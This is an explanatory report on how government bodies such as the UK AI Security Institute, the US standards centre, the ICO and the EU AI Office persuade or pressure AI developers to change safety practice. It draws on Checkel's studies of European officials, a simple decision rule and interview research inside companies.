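# How regulators persuade AI developers to change safety practice

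## What counts as persuading an AI developer

Governments often ask developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, to change how they test, guard or release those models. An official may ask for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its general release, or for a stronger safeguard, a measure that stops the model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. When a developer agrees, its managers may have come to believe that the danger is real, or they may have feared what the government would do if they refused. Outsiders usually see the agreement but not the reason for it.

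If good arguments are enough to change developers' practice, a testing institute with expert staff but no legal powers can do much of the persuading, and can start before a legislature has passed anything. If developers change only when they could be penalized for refusing, the institute depends on other bodies' powers. In this report, "regulator" means any public body that asks a developer to change its practice, including institutes that cannot punish anyone.

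### Persuasion, pressure and the threat in the background

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or values through reasons and evidence, so that they act differently without anyone paying or threatening them. Pressure changes behaviour through consequences such as fines, bans, lost access or bad publicity, and people can comply with it without changing what they believe or value.

The political scientist James Walsh draws the same line in *Persuasion in International Politics* (2005), where he defines persuasion as working on what the target thinks without changing the target's payoffs. He was writing about states, and he describes two schools. Constructivists hold that talk can change what an actor wants, including its idea of right and wrong. Rationalists take wants as fixed and hold that talk changes only beliefs about which policy leads to which result. Both kinds of change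 count as persuasion here. A developer would be persuaded in the constructivist sense if it came to care about people who will never be its customers. In the rationalist sense, a developer that had cared about them all along would be persuaded by learning that its model can do something it had thought impossible.

A background threat falls between argument and open pressure. It is a penalty or new law that nobody has invoked but that both sides know is possible. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In the same speech, he urged developers to listen to their own scientists and to hold back any system whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the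 announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. The minister was therefore making an appeal, with a law possible but not imminent. Whether a developer that heeded him would have been persuaded or pressed depends on whether its managers were responding to the appeal or to the possibility of a law.

### The four conditions

Researchers who study how government officials change their minds, especially Jeffrey Checkel, have proposed conditions that make persuasion more likely, and four of these matter for developers.

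- Uncertainty: the target faces a new problem and has no settled view of how to handle it. A firm that has already made up its mind has little use for advice.
- A trusted messenger: the target regards the speaker as competent and as one of its own group, or at least as fair.
- Deliberative argument: both sides give reasons, show evidence and could change their minds. Lecturing and demanding do not qualify.
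- A private setting: the two sides meet or write to each other away from the press and from political audiences, so that changing position costs less face.

Walsh argues that trust requires the listener to believe both that the speaker knows more than the listener does and that the speaker has reason to report that knowledge honestly. A government tester with access to secret intelligence may know things about weapons that a developer does not, but still fail to persuade the developer if it suspects the tester of wanting delay for some other reason. In Walsh's account, the most credible speakers want the same outcome as the listener. A speaker whose aims are in doubt can also send a costly signal, which is an action that someone who did not share the listener's aims would lose too much by taking.

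None of this was developed for companies. A company has shareholders, rivals and lawyers, and its engineers may be persuaded of something its board never hears about.

### A decision rule

Expected-utility reasoning, which Walsh's account rests on, puts argument and threat on one scale. Suppose that a developer makes a change when

pH + qF > c

Here p is the probability the developer assigns to the danger being real, and H is the harm it counts as its own and would avoid by making the change. Similarly, q is the probability it assigns to being penalized for refusing, and F is the size of that penalty. The cost of the change, c, includes money, delay and ground lost to competitors. Damage to the developer's reputation belongs in H if it would result from a real disaster, and in F if it would result from bad press that a regulator generates over a refusal.

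The numbers that follow are invented, and their units are arbitrary. Suppose a developer has p = 0.1, H = 20 and c = 4, and faces no penalty. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than 4, so the developer does nothing.

Then a testing body warns the developer. How far the warning should move p depends on how much more likely the body is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose the developer thinks the testers would give a warning nine times in ten if the danger were real and one time in ten if it were not. The warning is then nine times as likely if the danger is real, so the developer should multiply its initial odds of 1 to 9 by nine. That makes the odds even, and p rises to 0.5. Expected harm is now 10, and the developer acts.

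A body that the developer distrusts can send the identical letter with much less effect. If the developer expects that body to raise the alarm six times in ten even when nothing is wrong, the warning is only 1.5 times likelier if the danger is real. The odds become 1.5 to 9 and p creeps up to about 0.14. That is short of the 0.2 at which this developer would move without a penalty. (A warning would have to be more than 2.25 times likelier to get it there.)

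| Situation | p | pH | qF | Total | Does it act, with c = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, no penalty | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | No |
| Trusted warning | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Distrusted warning | 0.14 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | No |
| Penalty, no warning | 0.10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Distrusted warning with a weak threat | 0.14 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | Yes |

A developer may add a safeguard because it trusts a regulator's warning or only because of a penalty, and the safeguard alone doesn't show which. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the UK's data protection regulator announced in October 2026 that ten AI developers had changed their data practices. The regulator can both argue its case and impose fines, so either could explain the changes.

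If the penalty is removed, the pressed developer is back at 2 against 4 and has reason to drop a safeguard that has a monthly cost, while the persuaded developer keeps it. A one-off repair stays in place whatever the motive, so its survival is weak evidence of persuasion. In the table's last row, neither cause was enough by itself, since the weak threat without the warning adds up to only 3.5. In such a case, argument and threat both caused the change, and there is no good answer to which one "really" did.

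Argument can also work by changing H or c. A developer that comes to care about more of the harm has a larger H. If testers show it a cheaper way to build the safeguard, c falls, and at c = 1.5 our developer acts without any threat, even with its belief in the danger still at 0.1. Argument and threat are harder to separate when a threat carries evidence. A government that accepts a real loss to restrict a company's product has sent something close to Walsh's costly signal, and the company may reasonably conclude that officials know something about the danger that it doesn't. One act then raises both p and qF. Open threats can also lower p, if they convince a company that officials would say anything to get their way.

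### Who can punish and who can only ask

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and publishes research on them. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and pre-deployment access to leading models. That access depends on developers' consent, and although AISI can withhold praise for a model, it cannot stop its deployment. A committee of MPs counted the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar complaint in July 2026, that AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model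 testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and noted that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

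CAISI cannot punish developers, but other parts of government close to it can. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers US export controls. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A developer that shares a model with the centre's scientists may wonder who else will hear the results, which affects its trust in the centre as well as its fear of punishment.

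The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is a regulator in the ordinary sense. On 30 September 2026 a board-led Information Commission replaced the single Commissioner, with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. It is still called "the ICO", and recent legislation also lets it compel witnesses to attend interviews, according to Mondaq's *What The ICO’s Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026). The Data Protection Act 2018 allows it to fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Actual penalties can be far smaller. An ICO notice (2026) lists a £190,000 penalty for a firm that made nuisance calls to sell call blockers. The ICO's power over developers comes mainly from data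 protection law, so a model that explained how to make a pathogen without using anyone's personal data would be largely outside its reach.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Developers of these models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requiring a measure, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers there. On paper, this dialogue is deliberative argument held in private, but it takes place under the threat of a large fine.

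US federal departments are the hardest to classify. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the finished framework was still unpublished. Yet Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* described export control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with several agencies at once, and concluded that AI companies needed to keep the government happy after its dispute with Anthropic over the model Fable 5. A formally voluntary request has a q well above zero when it comes from an administration that has just used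 export controls on a competitor.

Elected politicians also make requests of AI developers. In late November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks and asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. 10 Downing Street's account, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions no penalty for declining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. An election can change q overnight, even if nothing new has been learned about what the models can do.

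### What to ask of each case

A report that a developer changed something after talking to a government needs checking against the same seven questions each time.

1. Who asked, and what could that body do if the developer refused?
2. What evidence did it bring?
3. In what setting did the exchange take place?
4. What threat stood behind the request, open or in the background?
5. What changed?
6. Did the change last?
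7. Would the firm have done it anyway?

A developer's own account is poor evidence of whether argument or threat changed its practice. A company under threat has good reason to describe the talks as a good conversation, and officials like to hear that their arguments worked. After negotiating with the government over the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a very productive process", while Axios described a scramble behind the scenes. Both descriptions may be accurate. Dates, documents and test results are better evidence. If a developer fixes a problem within days of a tester's detailed finding, before anyone has mentioned a penalty, that suggests argument prompted the fix.

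A firm's change in safety practice needs close examination because of decoupling, in which the firm adopts a policy on paper but its daily work stays the same. Pressure encourages decoupling when the regulator can inspect the policy but not the work, because a document takes little effort to write and removes most of the risk of punishment. A persuaded firm has less reason to stop at the document, though it can still fail to carry out what it sincerely decided to do.

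Whether the firm would have acted anyway is usually the hardest thing to establish. In the rule's terms, its pH may have exceeded c before anyone from the government contacted it, perhaps because its own staff had found the same flaw. Or c may have fallen because a rival had already adopted the safeguard, so adopting it would no longer put the firm at a disadvantage. The best check is to compare the firm with similar developers that nobody approached, but this is seldom possible because there are so few frontier companies and most are in touch with the same governments.

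## Case studies of officials: where the four conditions come from

Jeffrey Checkel, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, interviewed European officials through the 1990s to find out why they complied with new norms on citizenship and minority rights. The norms came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council wanted governments to make it easier for immigrants to become citizens, to tolerate dual citizenship and to give national minorities more room for their own languages and schools. Checkel expected little outright coercion in an organisation of democracies, so the Council was a good place to look for persuasion.

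### Checkel's conditions

Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, proposed five conditions, which he took from research in social psychology and communication. They concern what he calls argumentative persuasion, as opposed to manipulation, such as a politician working on a mass audience without any real exchange. In his wording, persuasion is more likely when:

- The listener is "in a novel and uncertain environment". A new issue, a crisis or a serious policy failure gives people a motive to analyse new information.
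- The listener has "few prior, ingrained beliefs" that contradict the message. Novices have less to give up.
- The speaker is "an authoritative member of the in-group" that the listener belongs to or wants to join. People look to such speakers to learn what a competent member of the group thinks.
- The speaker "does not lecture or demand" and argues seriously, which leaves the listener free to weigh the reasons.
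- The exchange happens in "less politicized and more insulated, private settings", where nobody is playing to an audience.

Checkel's working paper *Persuasion in International Institutions* (2002) adds group size to these. Persuasion was more likely in small groups, and he had earlier cited experiments in which small-group discussion repeatedly gave people a sense of belonging together.

The shorter list of four conditions drops group size and combines novelty and few prior beliefs into "uncertainty". That hides a difference, because someone can have very firm opinions about a new problem. One of the committee members Checkel studied had such opinions, and nobody could change them.

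People who simply update on evidence would also be easier to persuade when they are uncertain and have few prior beliefs. In the decision rule's terms, the same warning changes a weakly held p more. Checkel accepts this, but says that neither condition is sufficient and that the social part of persuasion depends on the speaker, the style of argument and the setting. Social influence is harder to separate from updating on evidence than he suggests, since Walsh's calculating listener also cares who is speaking.

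By 2005 Checkel was treating persuasion, which he called "normative suasion", as one of three routes to the same behaviour, alongside role playing and strategic calculation about rewards and penalties (Checkel 2005, in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*). Officials who play a role do what colleagues expect of someone in their position, without having thought much about whether it is right. Role playing is easy to overlook in a company, where a safety manager might arrange outside testing because colleagues expect safety managers to do so.

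### How he tried to tell persuasion from bargaining

For the country studies, Checkel interviewed 85 people who had taken part in the policy debates, and interviewed the same person twice where he could. He asked those who had been in one-to-one or small-group talks to rank four descriptions of what had happened (coercion, bargaining, imitation, persuasion) and to say whether their ranking had changed over time. He then compared their answers with press coverage, specialist publications and confidential Council of Europe documents. Political scientists call this method process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how a decision came about.

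Checkel judged officials' honesty by their consistency. He reasoned that an official who only pretended to be persuaded would give different reasons in different settings, and that one who had merely copied a foreign law would have little to say about its merits. This test catches careless pretenders but works less well on an official who drafted a law and has to defend it everywhere, since he will give the same reasons whether he believes them or not.

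### Ukraine and Germany

Ukraine was a new state with almost no citizenship specialists of its own, because Moscow had made the important decisions in Soviet times. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's administration, had studied constitutional law and local government as an academic. Boris Tarasyuk, the first deputy foreign minister, headed a commission that met repeatedly in private over two years and asked for advice at home and abroad. Council of Europe staff discussed the issues with these officials rather than lecturing them.

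Most of the people Checkel asked about these exchanges chose persuasion from his list. Chaliy spoke of "changing people's minds". Ukraine adopted a definition of citizenship that did not depend on ethnicity, a law giving minorities considerable cultural autonomy and, in 1996, a constitution that included both. Chaliy and Tarasyuk did not persuade the whole country, and some nationalist parties still disagreed, but the state was so centralised that changing the minds of a few officials was enough to change policy.

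Later in the decade Ukraine became something of a "problem child" for the Council, with disputes over the Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language, prisons and the death penalty. The officials had never built the machinery to carry out the new policies. The state's insulation from its citizens, which had made these officials easy to persuade, also meant that nobody pushed them to follow through. From outside, the result looks like decoupling, but the officials were sincere when they adopted the policies, and Checkel does not think they had changed their minds back.

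Germany was different in almost every respect. Its citizenship law dated from 1913 and was based on descent, and Chaliy's counterpart at the Interior Ministry had dealt with the subject for years. Churches, trade unions and the liberal press campaigned for dual citizenship, and a Berlin initiative launched in 1992 collected more than a million signatures. The campaigners already wanted reform and used the European norms to press for it. The leader of a Turkish organisation in Berlin was thrilled to have "additional ammunition" when Checkel showed him a draft of the new treaty.

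Checkel found little sign that senior politicians had been convinced. Helmut Kohl, the chancellor, was still warning against dual citizenship in autumn 1997, though a few younger Christian Democrats said discussions with immigrant groups had made them think again. A new government liberalised the law in 1999. Checkel attributes this mainly to the 1998 election, a new generation of politicians and well-organised interest groups, rather than to gradual persuasion. He thinks Germany might well have liberalised without any European norm.

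### Two committees in Strasbourg

The Council's committees can be compared more closely because one organisation ran them in the same years. In *"Going Native" in Europe?* (2001), Checkel followed the committee that rewrote the Council's rules on nationality. The committee met 17 times between 1992 and 1997, with 25 to 35 people attending, but much of the real debate happened in a working party of no more than ten. Under a 1963 treaty, governments were supposed to prevent dual nationality, but the number of dual nationals was rising fast, so the members knew the old policy was failing.

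Members argued about principles more in the working party than in the full committee, and more in the early years than at the end. At least two working-party members changed their position on dual nationality. Delegates from new member states in eastern Europe mostly listened and copied. One national representative, from a country where the idea of a single nationality was deeply entrenched, sat in the working party and attended about 34 days of meetings over nearly four years without changing their views. The talks turned into bargaining when the committee had to settle the final text in late 1995 and 1996.

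The committee on national minorities bargained throughout its five years. Checkel blames early politicisation: the war in Bosnia was in the news, and at one of the first sessions France and Turkey declared that they had no national minorities.

| | Ukraine | Germany | Nationality working party | Minorities committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problem | Yes, a new state | No, long-settled policy | Yes, the 1963 rule was failing | Unclear |
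| Few prior beliefs | Yes | Only some younger politicians | Mixed | No, fixed positions |
| Trusted messenger | Council of Europe staff | Unclear | Three respected members | Unclear |
| Deliberative argument | Yes | Rare | Yes, until the final text | Few attempts |
| Private setting | Yes | No | Yes, until the final text | Politicised early |
| How things moved | Persuasion | Public pressure, then an election | Persuasion, then bargaining | Bargaining |

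Nearly all the conditions held where Checkel found persuasion, and several were missing where he found bargaining or public pressure. The table therefore can't show which condition mattered most, or whether a regulator could do without one. Checkel acknowledges that five hypotheses are too many for so few cases. The most useful comparison is within the nationality committee, where the issue and many of the people stayed the same while the size of the meetings changed. Even there, the late turn to bargaining is hard to interpret. Politicisation may have caused it, but negotiators usually bargain when they have to agree on a final text.

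### Did he test the rival explanations?

Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who debated Checkel in print in 2001, thought constructivists were confirming their theories too easily. They found officials using the language of norms and took that as proof that norms had changed what the officials wanted. Self-interested officials would often have used the same language, so the evidence did not favour either explanation. Moravcsik praised Checkel's rigour, but he wanted rival explanations stated in advance and tested against each other.

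Checkel rejects the obvious rival explanation for the Ukrainian case, that a country wary of Russia would accept whatever European rules were on offer. He argues that much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, before Leonid Kuchma became president in July 1994 and Ukraine decided to seek closer ties with Western institutions. Until then, its politicians were debating neutrality. He also does not think Ukraine's large minorities explain its liberal laws, because Croatia, Hungary and Latvia handled theirs quite differently.

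The argument from timing is weaker than it looks. Tarasyuk's commission dated from June 1993 and its formal subject was Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe, so the officials learning the Council's norms were also preparing an application to join it. In a policy memo for an American research programme on Russian security, Checkel counts the chance to join the Council as an incentive, because membership signalled readmission to the club of European democracies. He concludes that incentives did the most to spread European norms and worked best when combined with teaching.

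*International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley, 2004) compared how three European organisations tried to get minority laws passed in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania during the 1990s. Kelley found that persuasion and social influence were not very effective when the organisations used them alone. Her study covers more governments than Checkel's and looks at particular laws, so it is better evidence of how often argument is enough. It does not show whether individual Ukrainian officials came to believe what they were saying.

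Checkel's papers on the nationality committee contain a small example of what worried Moravcsik. In *Building New Identities?* (2000), Checkel described a tension among members between a European and a national view of nationality, and called it a conflict of roles. A year later he described the same tension in nearly the same words, but called it uncertainty and counted it as support for his first condition. Both readings may be right, but evidence that can be relabelled so easily is a weak test of that condition.

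### Cornered speakers and true believers

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), object to trying to find out what people believe. They argue that a speaker often succeeds by basing a demand on principles that the opponent has already endorsed in front of an audience. The opponent can find no reply that the audience would accept, so he gives way whatever his private opinion. Their example is the Druze in Israel, who cited their army service to claim equal treatment from leaders who held up military service as the mark of a good citizen.

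Cornering an opponent is a form of pressure, because the opponent gives way to avoid looking like a hypocrite. A developer that has called its own technology dangerous is easy to corner this way. The tactic needs an audience, so a regulator that moves the conversation into private makes persuasion easier but can no longer corner the developer.

Checkel had already answered scholars who say that only people's words matter. He cares about belief because, as in the decision rule, a convinced official should keep complying after the incentives change. That is plausible, but Ukraine shows that conviction without staff and procedures doesn't last well either. He also doubts that politicians who keep repeating the language of human rights in public come to believe it. He says nobody has shown how this happens. He allows that publicity might work that way in the long run, but his own cases cover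 only the short run.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, criticised the line between persuasion and strategy on different grounds. Johnston (2005), in *Conclusions and Extensions*, suggests that deeply persuaded people may behave more strategically than others because they are true believers. Someone newly convinced that a cause matters has good reason to trade favours and choose arguments for effect. If so, strategic behaviour is not evidence against persuasion and may be a sign of it.

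Johnston's point makes Checkel's four-way ranking harder to interpret, because an interviewee who answers "bargaining" may be describing how people acted after they were convinced. This could have happened in the final months of the nationality committee. Johnston's point also makes persuasion harder to disprove. If sincere argument and hard bargaining both count as signs of conviction, researchers have to examine what people were bargaining for and whether that had changed since they joined.

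### Who is speaking

Checkel came to think that the speaker often matters more than the argument. He writes that people who do fieldwork find that minds change because the persuader is appealing and the listener is open, and that a weak debater with a correct argument may persuade no one. In the nationality committee, the Swiss, Italian and Austrian members had the greatest reputation for persuading others. Checkel reports that three interviewees named them without prompting and particularly praised the Austrian, Ulrich Hack. His notes show that these interviewees were two of the committee's secretaries and Hack himself.

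Experiments give firmer support. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students identical articles and varied only the supposed source. For example, some students were told that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. On net, about 23% of students moved towards the article's view with a trusted source, compared with 7% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had gone, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. An institute that wins a point through its reputation may therefore want to get the decision in writing fairly soon.

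Group membership affects people's views independently of a policy's content. Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party over Policy* (2003), showed American students a welfare proposal and told them which party supported it. Liberals backed even a harsh scheme if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most of the students said afterwards that they had decided based on the proposal's content. So when a study asks people whether arguments changed their minds, they may sincerely say yes and be wrong.

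Checkel's condition about messengers also does not distinguish between speakers from a group the listener belongs to and speakers from one the listener wants to join. The first can offer only fellowship and expertise, but the second may have some say over admission, as Ukrainians perhaps thought the Council's staff did. The listener may therefore defer to the second partly out of ambition.

### What process tracing can establish

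Checkel calls his studies plausibility probes, meaning trial runs for a theory, but they do establish some things well. Confidential minutes written at the time show who argued for what and when. If someone changed position before any incentives changed, that is good evidence against a purely strategic explanation. There is little room for doubt where minutes, repeated interviews and later conduct all agree, as they do for the committee member who never changed position.

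The method is much worse at measuring how often persuasion happens. Checkel chose Germany and Ukraine because they differed in history and institutions, and he expected persuasion in only one of them. Many members of the nationality committee held liberal views before it first met, so their agreement at the end was partly due to who had been invited. *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (Checkel, 2004), a later survey of the research, found little evidence of officials "going native" in European institutions. Checkel also looked only at whether the listener changed position. His cases therefore can't show whether persuaders do better when they are visibly willing to change position too, a willingness that is a large part of what deliberative argument means.

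Checkel also had not yet interviewed any of the nationality committee's novices when he wrote up the case, although the theory is that novices are the easiest people to persuade. To separate the effects of the conditions, he would have needed cases in which only one was absent, such as a respected colleague lecturing an inexperienced delegate in private. Everyone he studied answered to a government or a cause, and none had shareholders to satisfy or a competitor about to release a rival product.

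## Interviews and surveys: how an argument moves through a company

In Ukraine, the Council of Europe had to convince a few officials who could then write the policy themselves. At a company, the employee who talks to a regulator usually can't order a change to a model, and the executives who can order one hear the argument second-hand.

An official who changes position mostly risks embarrassment, while a company manager has to explain the cost to investors and may lose customers to a rival. Injured people can also sue a company over what it admits. A developer knows far more about its own model than an outside tester does, whereas Ukraine's officials were learning about citizenship law from the Council's staff. A company is easier to change in one respect, because a convinced chief executive doesn't need a parliament's votes.

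### The people who have to agree

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI products. It defines "responsible AI" broadly to include fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so the review is partly the industry's description of itself. It also lists frontier developers, and legal and policy staff at any company, among the groups that researchers have neglected. This section therefore combines studies of different firms to describe how an argument moves through a company.

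A policy or legal employee is often the first to hear from the regulator and has to turn the request into something an engineer could do. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared for this. Engineers may also understand the request differently from how the regulator meant it. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, a 2025 interview study of people who build software on top of AI models, participants asked about "AI safety" described particular technical failures in their own products. Such a team might read a letter asking for "robust safeguards" as a request to fix a bug it already had in mind.

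Some of these employees have real influence. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field. They credit privacy professionals, alongside the Federal Trade Commission, campaigners and the press, with moving companies beyond consent forms and towards protecting customers' expectations of privacy. Because they picked leaders, their study shows what a strong privacy officer can do but offers little evidence about ordinary ones.

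Next, the safety staff judge whether the regulator is right. They may already agree that AI is dangerous. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. The interviewees included seven current and four former researchers at frontier developers. Those at the companies said that colleagues regularly discussed the risks and that leaders encouraged it.

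Staff at frontier developers may be less impressed by who is speaking. One former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Another researcher, still at a developer, thought academics were less well informed than many politicians. If that attitude is common, staff won't trust a government tester for being a professor, but they might trust one who had spent a few years at a rival developer. The sample is small, though. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and all 11 of the current and former frontier staff were research scientists, so none could describe how a lawyer or a chief executive reacts.

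Safety staff who agree with the regulator still have to convince the executives. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) expects AI developers generally to divide responsibility this way, and warns that a poor safety culture can lead senior managers to underestimate risk. Staff may also disagree with each other, as they did at OpenAI over a user's account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

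In the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, employees often met resistance from leadership when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. More than 120 of the papers report that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products.

There is much less evidence about boards and investors. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said that AI labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue, but the founder was describing other people's companies. Still, financial pressure came up in ten of the 25 interviews as a reason to release models that could help with AI research.

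Finally, engineers have to build the safeguard, usually on a schedule set by a product team. Deng and colleagues found more than 100 papers in which the available guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply to development work. Even if everyone up to the board accepts the argument, the safeguard may still not get built because nobody has the time or knows what to build.

A request that has to convince so many groups can fail even if each is fairly receptive. If each of five groups had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a convinced chief executive makes everyone below more receptive. That is a reason for a regulator to start near the top, and to check later what happened further down.

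### Staff who borrow the regulator's threat

Employees who want more safety work have to persuade their own managers, and Deng and colleagues report that staff often cite regulatory risk to win support. They present the work as necessary for operating in regulated markets, and this argument works best in firms that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Laws that are not yet in force also help, because companies wrote internal policies, found money and created jobs in expectation of regulation.

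Persuasion and a background threat can both influence one decision, with different people responding to each. Suppose a government tester shows an engineer that a model's safeguard fails. The tester makes no threat, and the evidence convinces the engineer. She then tells her manager that the company could be in trouble under the EU's AI Act, because she knows that will get her two weeks of staff time. If researchers later interview them, the engineer will talk about the evidence and the manager will talk about the law. In the decision rule, the evidence raised the engineer's p, and her warning raised the manager's qF.

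This is probably the most useful finding in the review for a testing institute without powers. Even a remote penalty can give convinced employees an argument to use with unconvinced managers. A threat may not always be necessary. Staff told researchers that they also appealed to long-term profit, reputation or customers' demands, and that managers were more willing when the work took less effort. But many staff thought arguments from profit tended to produce superficial changes.

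Interviews are a good way to learn which arguments employees use on their managers and which obstacles they run into. Employees know much less about why a manager said yes, or whether the company would have acted anyway. Staff who do safety work also have an interest in saying that it is underfunded. More interview studies will repeat the same bias if they recruit similar people, most of them in the United States and Europe.

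Interviewing the same people again helps a little. Vaast, one researcher in the review, spoke to the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. A change in the sample can't explain this shift, though it is still a shift in what the practitioners perceived.

A better check is to compare the interviews with physical measurements, as Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) did in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, a study of 14 pulp and paper mills in Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They interviewed environmental managers at every mill and usually the mill manager too, and for many mills they also spoke to regulators and local activists. They asked what managers had done about particular problems and why. Before analysing the pollution figures, they used the answers to sort the mills by management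 style, from "Reluctant Compliers", who did the minimum and took short cuts if nobody was watching, to "True Believers", who explained environmental spending partly as the right thing to do. They also had a category for outright laggards, but no mill fitted it.

Mills with more committed managers polluted less, so the interviews about specific decisions evidently picked up a real difference between managers. The correlation was 0.76 for organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water, 0.66 for suspended solids and 0.57 for chlorinated compounds. The country or state a mill was in made no consistent difference, even though American regulators had a reputation for being much quicker to punish.

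It is harder to say that conviction caused the cleaner water. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more committed managers at the end of the decade (a correlation of 0.62), so money may explain both the commitment and the cleaner water. With only 14 mills, Kagan and colleagues couldn't separate the causes statistically. They also suspect that the worst companies refuse to let researchers in. Researchers who interview AI developers have no pollution figures to check the answers against. The closest equivalent is probably the results of independent attacks on a model's safeguards.

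### The company knows more than the regulator

A developer has the training records, the internal test results and the logs of how people use the model. When an outside tester warns of a danger, the developer can reply that its monitoring would catch the problem. The tester may be unable to check this reply, which could be honest but wrong. Checkel's uncertainty condition is hard to meet here because the developer, who is the target of persuasion, is rarely the less informed party.

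The gap is widest for models that a developer uses only internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders can judge the risks of internal use only if they have access like an employee's. Pilot assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that this could work, but they were limited and left out some safety-critical matters. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 17 of whom expected developers or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and AI research to themselves. If they are right, regulators will know less about the models they would most want to discuss than about released ones.

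Employees could fill the gap but have reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites confidentiality agreements, and experiments in which groups behaved more dishonestly when they shared a reward. Employees share a reward when a successful launch raises their company's value. The paper suggests anonymous surveys and private interviews with staff. Unlike Checkel's private setting, these protect employees from their employer as well as from the press.

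A regulator can do better by bringing something the company doesn't have. A working attack on a safeguard is ideal because the developer can test it and hardly needs to trust the regulator. Asking for information may also meet less opposition than asking for a limit. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on "red lines" (thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments), but almost all favoured some form of transparency.

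### When agreeing looks like admitting fault

A regulator would welcome a letter saying, "You are right, our safeguard was inadequate," but the company's lawyer would strongly object to sending it, because someone harmed later could show it to a court. According to the same paper on compliance reviews, evidence that a company knew about a harm and failed to respond properly may establish negligence.

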